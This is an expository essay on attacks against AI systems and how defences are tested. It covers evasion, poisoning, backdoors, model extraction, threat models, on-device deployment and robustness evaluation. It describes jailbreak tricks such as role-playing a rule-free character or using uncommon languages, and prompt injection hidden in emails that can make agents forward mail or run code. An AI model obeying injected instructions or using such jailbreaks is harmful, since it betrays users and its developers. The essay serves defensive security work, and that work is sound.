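# Testing defences against attacks on AI systems, and weighing the security of running AI models on user devices

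## The attacks, the defences and the places a model can run

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Organisations use AI to filter spam, read road signs, check identity documents and answer customers, and in each case someone could gain if the system fails in a particular way. Developers therefore add protections, which testers check by attacking the system and counting how often they succeed. This count means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can reach, and how much they can spend.

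How exposed an AI model is to attack depends partly on where it runs. A company can keep the model on its own servers, where customers reach it over a network, or install it on every customer's phone, where an attacker can spend as long as they like working out how it operates.

### What a trained model is

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the arithmetic that combines them with an input. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Using the model, called inference, means computing y = f(x; w), where x is the input converted to numbers, w is the weights and y is the output. In an image classifier, y is a list of scores, one for each possible label, and the system picks the label with the highest score. In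 a language model, y is a list of scores, one for each possible next fragment of text. The software uses these scores to pick a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

*SoK*, a review of the security of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists the contents of a model file: the model's structure, its weights, the format of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as the list of labels or the vocabulary. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and a reviewer cannot check them line by line for flaws, as one might with ordinary software.

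### The families of attack

Research communities use different names for the same attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary. It separates predictive systems, which label or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Attackers of generative systems may have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the system to do what its owner has forbidden.

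In the oldest family of attacks, which the taxonomy calls evasion, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model itself alone. Given an input x that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, often small, that makes the model misclassify x + δ although a person would still recognise it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. In another, researchers printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer pass as somebody else in a facial recognition system. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing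 pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation.

Language models brought the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character that has no rules, or make a forbidden request in a less common language. The second trick can work because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of the model's training, so the model can understand the request without having been trained to refuse it in that language.

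In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a message. The attacker is usually a stranger to the conversation, and the user is often the victim. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands, so text inside a document can act as an order. (The NIST taxonomy calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because it also counts it as prompt injection when users directly override the developer's instructions.) Email is an everyday example. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An injection does more damage when the model runs inside an agent, which is software that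 lets a model use tools, because a hijacked agent can forward private mail or run code.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. They wanted their later malicious messages to get through. Models trained on the public web are vulnerable in a different way, because dataset publishers often distribute a list of web addresses rather than the content itself. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they serve.

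A backdoor is the stealthier form of poisoning. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to one the researchers had chosen. The classifier learned to link the patch with that label and gave the label to any image with the patch. Later experiments against facial recognition used sunglasses and earrings as the trigger. A model with a backdoor can behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so good results on ordinary test images are no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

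The last family of attacks extracts the model or information about its training data. An attacker can copy the model's weights from wherever they are stored, or partly work them out by sending many queries. Researchers have used queries to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models. Vassilev and colleagues observe that stealing a model is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has the weights can search for adversarial examples far more efficiently. Training data can also leak through a model's output. A language model given the opening words of a passage about a real person will sometimes complete the passage with that person's actual email address or phone number. Even the fact that a record was in the training set can be sensitive, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease.

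### The kinds of defence

Developers can train a model against attacks by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching it the correct answers. They can screen the model's inputs and outputs with filters, which are usually smaller classifiers. They can screen the training data and drop samples that look out of place. They can also limit what a successful attack achieves by isolating the model, either giving it few permissions or keeping untrusted text away from any component that can act. For some classifiers, they can provide a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the answer.

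Such certificates cover few cases, and elsewhere the evidence for a defence is empirical. Cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that commonly used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Vassilev has since proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The theorem does not give attackers a way to find a prompt that works, and testing is needed to establish how hard that search is for a particular system and attacker.

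### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal values and compute gradients. A gradient gives how fast the output changes as each number in the input rises. The attacker can use these rates to choose which pixels to change, and in which direction, to build an adversarial example. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a single backward pass through the model computes the rates for all of them.

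With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, so what the outputs contain matters a good deal. If they include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the slopes by experiment. The attacker raises one number in the input by a small amount h, lowers it from its original value by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. Repeating this for every number in the image above takes 301,056 queries for one gradient, but better methods need far fewer.

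If the system returns only its final answer, a small change to the input usually leaves that answer the same. The attacker can still start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it in small random steps towards the original picture, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. The search then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Black-box attacks once needed many queries, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can usually evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000.

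The taxonomy calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's structure but not its weights. Attackers who lack access to a model can still work on a different one, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. They can train a substitute or download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and alter), attack it with white-box methods, and try the results on the real target. For this reason, and because secrets leak, testers often give the attacker in their tests more access than they expect a real one to have.

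### What a test measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and testers can calculate it by attempt or by goal. Suppose they try each of 100 forbidden requests 50 times, and get a forbidden answer exactly once for 20 of them. The rate is 0.4% by attempt (20 in 5,000) and 20% by goal (20 in 100). Both figures are correct, but the second matters more to an attacker who is willing to keep trying.

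An attack's success rate also depends on the whole system under test, not only on the attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) took published attacks on sign-reading models and tried them on commercial driving systems. It reports success rates of 100% against certain functions of certain products, but much lower rates overall than earlier academic work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems have a spatial memory for signs, which the academic models lacked.

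A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything, so testers also need the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks or flags. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million web pages carry a real prompt injection, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will flag 9,999 harmless pages and at most 100 harmful ones. Google had this problem when it searched public web pages for prompt injections. A search for typical phrases turned up mostly benign text, much of it research papers and security articles about prompt injection, so the company used a language model to check the candidates. According to SecurityWeek, human reviewers then checked the results, and the remaining examples were a mixture of pranks, search-engine tricks, attempts to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance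 and some malicious attacks.

The third measure, accuracy on ordinary inputs, is the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. A classifier that answers "stop sign" to every picture is useless, even though altering a picture never changes its answer. Training a model against attacks usually reduces its accuracy on unattacked inputs too, though less severely.

### Where the model runs

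In the server arrangement, the provider keeps the model on its own or rented machines. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a cloud provider that holds the model and a client that holds private prompts and receives responses. The client sends its prompts to the provider and has no access to the weights.

On-device processing runs the whole computation on the user's own phone or computer. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a skin-cancer app photographs a patch of skin, converts the picture into numbers, runs a model stored on the phone and shows a prediction, without using a server. Developers choose this for privacy, speed and lower network traffic, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) explains. They often quantise the model, storing its weights at lower precision, so that it fits on small hardware.

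A split setup uses both the phone and a server. A small model on the phone may handle easy requests and pass hard ones to a larger model on the server, or the phone may compute the first layers of a single model and send the intermediate results to the server, which computes the remaining layers.

These arrangements largely determine what an attacker can see. On a server, the model's owner decides whether to return scores or only answers, how many queries a customer may send, and whom to ban after reading the logs. On a device, the owner loses most of those controls. Huang and colleagues write that attackers can extract the full model by reverse-engineering the app or dumping the phone's memory. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) adds that attackers can then query the model without any rate limit, and that malware can easily switch off whatever logging the developer built in. If every customer receives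 the same file, an attacker doesn't need the victim's phone to develop an attack and can instead install the app, work out the attack at home and use it on somebody else. When a model is split, the attacker may have white-box access to the part on the phone and black-box access to the rest.

There are exceptions in both directions. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to keep a language model's weights inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the phone's processor that the main operating system cannot read. Its threat model excludes physical attacks on memory. Conversely, running an open-weight model on a well-guarded server does not keep the weights secret, since an attacker can download the same ones.

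A test result from one place is therefore a poor guide to security in another. Suppose a company attacks its server model under a limit of 1,000 queries, with no scores returned, and finds a success rate of 2%. If it later ships that model inside an app, attackers will have far more access than the test allowed, so the 2% figure is almost useless for predicting how often they will succeed. Applying a phone result to a server is safer, since a model that resists white-box attacks on a phone should also resist an attacker who sees only its answers. Even then, the server version may have different weights because it was not quantised, and it may be connected to tools and private data that the phone version never had.

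## Stating what a defence must withstand

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model that reads incoming messages, including those from strangers, and can send replies. The security team adds a filter and reports that "the filter stops prompt injection". Read literally, the claim is false as soon as anyone gets one injection through, which somebody will, but if it means only that the filter helps, no result could count against it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) identifies the same problem in research, where a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

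The team needs to make a plausible claim about its defences that testing could show to be false. Herley argues in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that no test can show an arbitrary system to be secure, but an observation can always refute the claim that its defences are sufficient. Testers therefore learn most from a claim when they try hard to refute it and fail. They can only try if the team has said exactly what "sufficient" means.

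### The parts of a testable claim

A claim about a defence starts with the asset it protects and an attacker who wants something from that asset. Which failures count depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless programs that an attacker causes to be flagged as malicious.

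The claim must also state the attacker's access, meaning what they can change and by how much. Researchers who study images usually require that D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how much the altered image x′ differs from the original x, and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. This limit makes little sense for malware, where the attacker can rewrite as much of the file as they like provided the program still does its damage. It also makes little sense for email, where an outsider can write anything to the assistant, but only in a message.

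The statement should then specify the attacker's knowledge of the defence, their budget, and a definition of success that two judges would apply in the same way. "The assistant behaved badly" is too vague, but a judge can check a log to see whether "a marked file left the company". The statement should also say whether the tolerated success rate is measured per attempt or per goal.

The last part is how much harm to ordinary use is tolerated. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends that they report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, rather than once per model, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. By that reasoning, a claim about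 the email assistant would no longer apply if the company connected it to the payroll system.

People who attack a defence must also keep to these limits. Carlini and colleagues say that if the designers claim their defence resists changes of up to 1.5 by one measure of distance, an attack that is small only by another measure does not break it, though they consider such an attack useful research. A company has more reason to worry about attacks outside the claim, because they can still empty the mailbox without disproving it.

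### What the attacker knows

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

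The same reasoning applies to AI. Details of a defence can leak when staff change jobs or suppliers publish documentation, and an attacker can learn a good deal about a filter by watching what it blocks. A company can replace a leaked key in a moment, but it may need months to replace a leaked filter design. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

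A model's owner can keep its weights secret, like a cryptographic key, but they are expensive to replace, and queries can reveal parts of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box testing as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle and as the most accurate measure of a defence because it permits the strongest attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower standard, requiring a credible threat model to grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to send queries. This lower standard is defensible for a model on a guarded server if the owner lists the secrecy of the weights as an assumption, but it is much harder to defend for a model that ships to customers' phones.

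Secrecy can still delay an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a defence with a hidden check. The attack success rate was 76% without using any knowledge of how it worked and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy lowered the success rate, but a company that relied on it would still have been badly exposed. It makes sense to keep a filter's details private, but to write and test the claim as if the attacker had them.

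### What the attacker can spend

The attacker's budget determines which attacks a test includes. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known program for attacking language models, runs for 500 steps and sends the model 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text. A claim that limits the attacker to 1,000 queries therefore excludes GCG. The budget should also include hours of skilled work, because experts still find attacks that programs miss.

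Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against attackers with a large amount of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, and a test with little computing power partly measures the attacker's limits. They accept that some real protections, such as encryption, hold only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. But they don't consider a defence secure on those grounds if a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run most AI) can break it in 24 hours. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly argues that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attack takes ten seconds against it instead of one. Testing with more computing power also has a practical advantage, because a defence that survives should also survive an attacker with the same access and less computing power, whereas surviving a weaker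 attacker doesn't show that it would survive a stronger one.

Critics object that real attackers rarely work this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point to abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics, and call for threat models built around cost. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise start from a gap between the threats academics study and how organisations use AI.

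Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against building robust models, since these cost more to train and are usually less accurate. Their simplest calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. If the ordinary model has accuracy A and a share p of its inputs are attacks, the robust model is the better choice only if its accuracy is less than A × p below A. With A at 95% and p at 1%, that is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

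The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the same equation allows the robust model to lose about 48 percentage points. Their advice is therefore sound for a product that few people attack and where a successful attack does little damage, but poor for an assistant that could send a confidential contract to a competitor.

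Much of the dispute goes away if the company states the minimum time or money needed to break its defence. Testing can't prove that a filter is unbreakable, but a tester can refute the claim that breaking it takes more than 40 hours of skilled work by doing it in 12. The company should also say whether the figure is for finding a method or for each use of it. Few thieves would spend $8,000 to find a method that opens one mailbox, but if the same method opens 10,000 mailboxes, it costs only 80 cents per mailbox.

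### A claim for the email assistant

The company can now replace "the filter stops prompt injection" with something a tester could refute. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Asset | The private contents of employees' mailboxes |
| Attacker | An outsider with no company account who wants those contents |
| Access | Can send each targeted employee up to 20 emails, with any wording and attachments, and sees any replies |
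| Knowledge of the defence | Knows how the assistant and filter work, including their written instructions, but does not have the weights of either |
| Budget | 40 hours of skilled work and $5,000 of computing in total, including practice on a copy of the system that returns only its final replies |
| Success | The assistant sends private contents to anyone outside the company without the employee's approval |
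| Tolerated success rate | At most 2% of targeted mailboxes, where a mailbox is lost if any of the 20 emails works |
| Tolerated harm to ordinary use | The filter blocks at most 0.5% of harmless messages from outside |

To test this, the company could set up 200 dummy mailboxes, put a marked secret in each and pay people to try to steal the secrets within the budget. If they get secrets out of 30 mailboxes, the success rate is 15% and the claim is false. If they succeed only by logging in as an employee, the claim stands because it covers only outsiders. The company then has to decide whether it also wants a claim about insiders. The limit on blocked mail needs a separate test on ordinary messages. If 2,000 harmless outside messages arrive each day, the limit allows the filter to block ten of them.

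Success is the hardest part to define. The assistant's job includes answering strangers, so a thief can obtain the secret in a reply to their own message, without getting the assistant to write to a suspicious address. A definition based on unfamiliar recipients would miss this simplest form of theft, so the table defines success by what leaves the company. That definition still misses other harms. Nasr and colleagues include unauthorised emails and deleted files among the possible effects of prompt injection. An attacker who got the assistant to send a false payment instruction in an employee's name would not count as successful under this table, and the company would need another claim to cover that.

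The claim is about the whole assistant, so the company could meet it without improving the filter, for example by requiring the employee to approve any reply that draws on other messages in the mailbox.

### From a claim to a safety case

The theft of an email leaves a trace in the company's own logs. When someone misuses a general chatbot, the harm happens elsewhere and perhaps months later, so a developer has more trouble saying what success rate it can tolerate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a process in five steps:

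1. State the requirements that the safeguards must satisfy.
2. List and describe the safeguards.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work, with outside parties either producing some of it or assessing it.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

For the first step, a developer can rewrite the rules in its usage policy as requirements for its safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such attacks. That requirement alone is no easier to test than the claim about the email filter, and the institute advises also stating which attackers it covers and any assumptions behind it.

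The institute distinguishes system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, stop people who can already use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers away from the model entirely. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, and might include rewards for people who report new jailbreaks. Sorting defences this way helps a developer see which ones a claim depends on. Anyone can send an email, so the email assistant has almost no access safeguards against outsiders and depends almost entirely on system safeguards.

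The five steps do not specify how good the safeguards have to be. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work out one answer for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their main claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected large-scale harm, which the developer might measure in deaths or financial damage per year. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

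In the main test, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer tests bans separately. It tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban, based on how long another team takes to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust this penalty to account for illegal methods that the team can't try. If someone spends 30 hours on jailbreaks and incurs four bans with a five-hour penalty each, the developer records 50 hours.

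An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by the time people put into them. The developer computes R with the safeguarded assistant available and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which the developer compares with T.

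In the calculation, safeguards add delay. Suppose a novice needs 200 useful requests and makes 10 a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If the tests suggest that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 50 days. The harm falls because fewer people will persist that long.

Testing continues after release, and the developer promises that if the forecast harm approaches the threshold T, it will fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they check it against a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the harm takes three months to cross the threshold.

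The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates. Clymer and colleagues describe a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and for several steps of the argument the only evidence they list is expert assessment. They say that some of the model's assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions. But if too much caution leads to repeated false alarms, evaluations would burden companies for no benefit. A developer can avoid the calculation by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability even without safeguards, an alternative in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The method suits only slow harms. If an attacker needs just a few answers and can act within days, a month is far too long to respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

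## Testing classifiers against altered inputs

A developer can make a more exact claim about an image classifier than about an email assistant or a chatbot. For example, the developer might claim that the classifier labels at least 60% of a set of test images correctly, even when an attacker with white-box access changes every colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. Nobody has to judge what counts as success, because each label is either right or wrong. To test the claim, a tester searches the permitted changes to each image for one that makes the classifier mislabel it.

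A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right. If the search finds a harmful change to an image, the classifier is certainly vulnerable on that image. A failed search is less conclusive, because there may be no harmful change or the search may have been too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, and researchers have repeatedly published figures that were far too high.

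### Searching for an adversarial example

Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a tester can't try every combination of changes and follows the gradient instead. The tester first picks a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.1, this loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. The tester then tries to

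maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change and ε the perturbation limit.

Most testers do this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The step size α sets how far each number moves. The projection Π returns any number that has moved past the limit to the limit itself.

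Suppose an image has only two numbers, x = (0.50, 0.20), and the correct label's score exceeds the only other label's score by s = 4x₂ − 2x₁ + 0.35. This lead is 0.15, so the classifier is right. If the tester uses −s as the loss, the gradient is (2, −4) and its signs are (+1, −1). With α = 0.02, the first step gives (0.52, 0.18) and cuts the lead to 0.03. The second step would give (0.54, 0.16), but with ε = 0.03 the projection moves the image back to (0.53, 0.17). The lead is now −0.03, so the classifier gives the wrong label.

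Arithmetic can also show when no attack can work, because this classifier is so simple. Changing each number by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most 6ε, so the classifier is safe whenever ε is below 0.025. In a real network, the gradient changes with the input, and a search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere.

Testers therefore restart the search from random points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. Their model's robust accuracy was 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

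### Detectors and an attacker who knows about them

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Carlini and Wagner first attacked as if no detector existed, and six of the ten performed much worse than their designers had believed. They then wrote attacks with full knowledge of each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

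One of these defences trained the classifier to give attacks an extra label, "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program on the retrained classifier, treating the extra label as one more answer to avoid, and succeeded every time. The average size of the change needed rose by only 10%. On colour photographs, about which the designers had made no claim, the defence caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of harmless images.

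When the detector is a separate model, the attacker needs a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so testers can test a defence badly even when they know exactly how it works.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless for a search but leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. Suppose a designer multiplies all the scores by 100. The classifier's answers stay the same because the order of the scores does. But if the correct label led its only rival by 5, it now leads by 500, and the rival's probability falls from about 0.7% to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers common in these models can't represent anything that small and round it to zero. The gradient of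 the cross-entropy then becomes zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model whose gradient was zero almost everywhere for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Some defences included an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The researchers ran these defences normally but computed the gradient with a smooth function in place of that operation. Other defences made random changes to the image or the network, so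 the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The same work lists five signs of masked gradients, though it warns that they may not reveal every case:

- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means the white-box attack is failing. One defence, which recoded each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made on another model. A better white-box attack then brought it down to 30%.
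- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the change. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Trying random changes, perhaps 100,000 of them, turns up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger ε does not noticeably raise the attack success rate.

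The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The researchers could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below the level claimed for it.

### Adaptive tests that fell short

Designers soon began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers tested almost no new defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. The researchers chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one using well-known techniques. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

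One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted tiny changes in the image to make the output jump, so that the gradient would be meaningless. They tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have worked better.

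Another defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores, both with and without the noise, resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then detected none of the altered images, though it still wrongly rejected some harmless ones.

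No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. Testers also keep finding masked gradients. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews two studies from 2025. One found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain settings. The other examined defences that clean up images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and found that they had looked strong because earlier testers computed the gradients incorrectly.

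### A current testing procedure

Testers can start with a standard set of attacks, which is cheap and catches many weak defences. Croce and Hein built the most widely used set, AutoAttack, so that it has no settings to tune. It runs four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using cross-entropy as its loss.
2. The same method with a loss built from a ratio of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so that form of masking has no effect on it.
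3. An attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. A black-box attack that uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap, its robust accuracy against both is 20%, although testing with either attack alone would give 60%.

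Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and results for the k-Winners-Take-All defence support treating it as only a minimum. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, listed one version of that defence at 18.50% robust accuracy in late 2020, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a version built on a different network to 0.16%.

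The tester next writes an attack for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence at once where possible, and otherwise finding the one or two components that matter most. The tester should choose the loss carefully, because with a bad one even a perfect search can end at an image that the classifier labels correctly. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest attack, since its failure is easier to explain.

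The last stage is to check that the attack has converged, meaning that more computation would not make it noticeably stronger. The tester runs it with more steps and more random starts to see whether accuracy keeps falling. Repeating the attack can often cut accuracy by 10% or more on its own, according to Tramèr and colleagues. The tester should also plot the loss at each step to check that it climbs and then levels off.

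A level loss curve doesn't prove that an attack has reached the highest loss it could. Croce and Hein compared their version of PGD with one that kept the same step size throughout. The fixed-step version levelled off too early at every step size they tried, and their own version reached a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues saw close agreement between random starts, but this evidence is limited too, because every start used the same method and could have missed the same adversarial examples. Their defence has still held up well. RobustBench listed it at 44.04% in late 2020, about two points below the figure they had published three years earlier.

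### When the attack is faulty

All of this depends on the attack program working as intended. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) checked 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine models. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. They then scored each attack against the smallest successful change that any attack in the collection had found for each image. A score of 100% means the attack matched this best result on every image.

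Under one measure of distance, an attack scored 90.9% in its designers' own code but 26% in a popular software library. By default, the library's version made five random starts instead of the original's one, so it used up its allowance before it could search for smaller changes. A larger allowance might have narrowed the gap, but a tester relying on the default settings would have overrated the defence.

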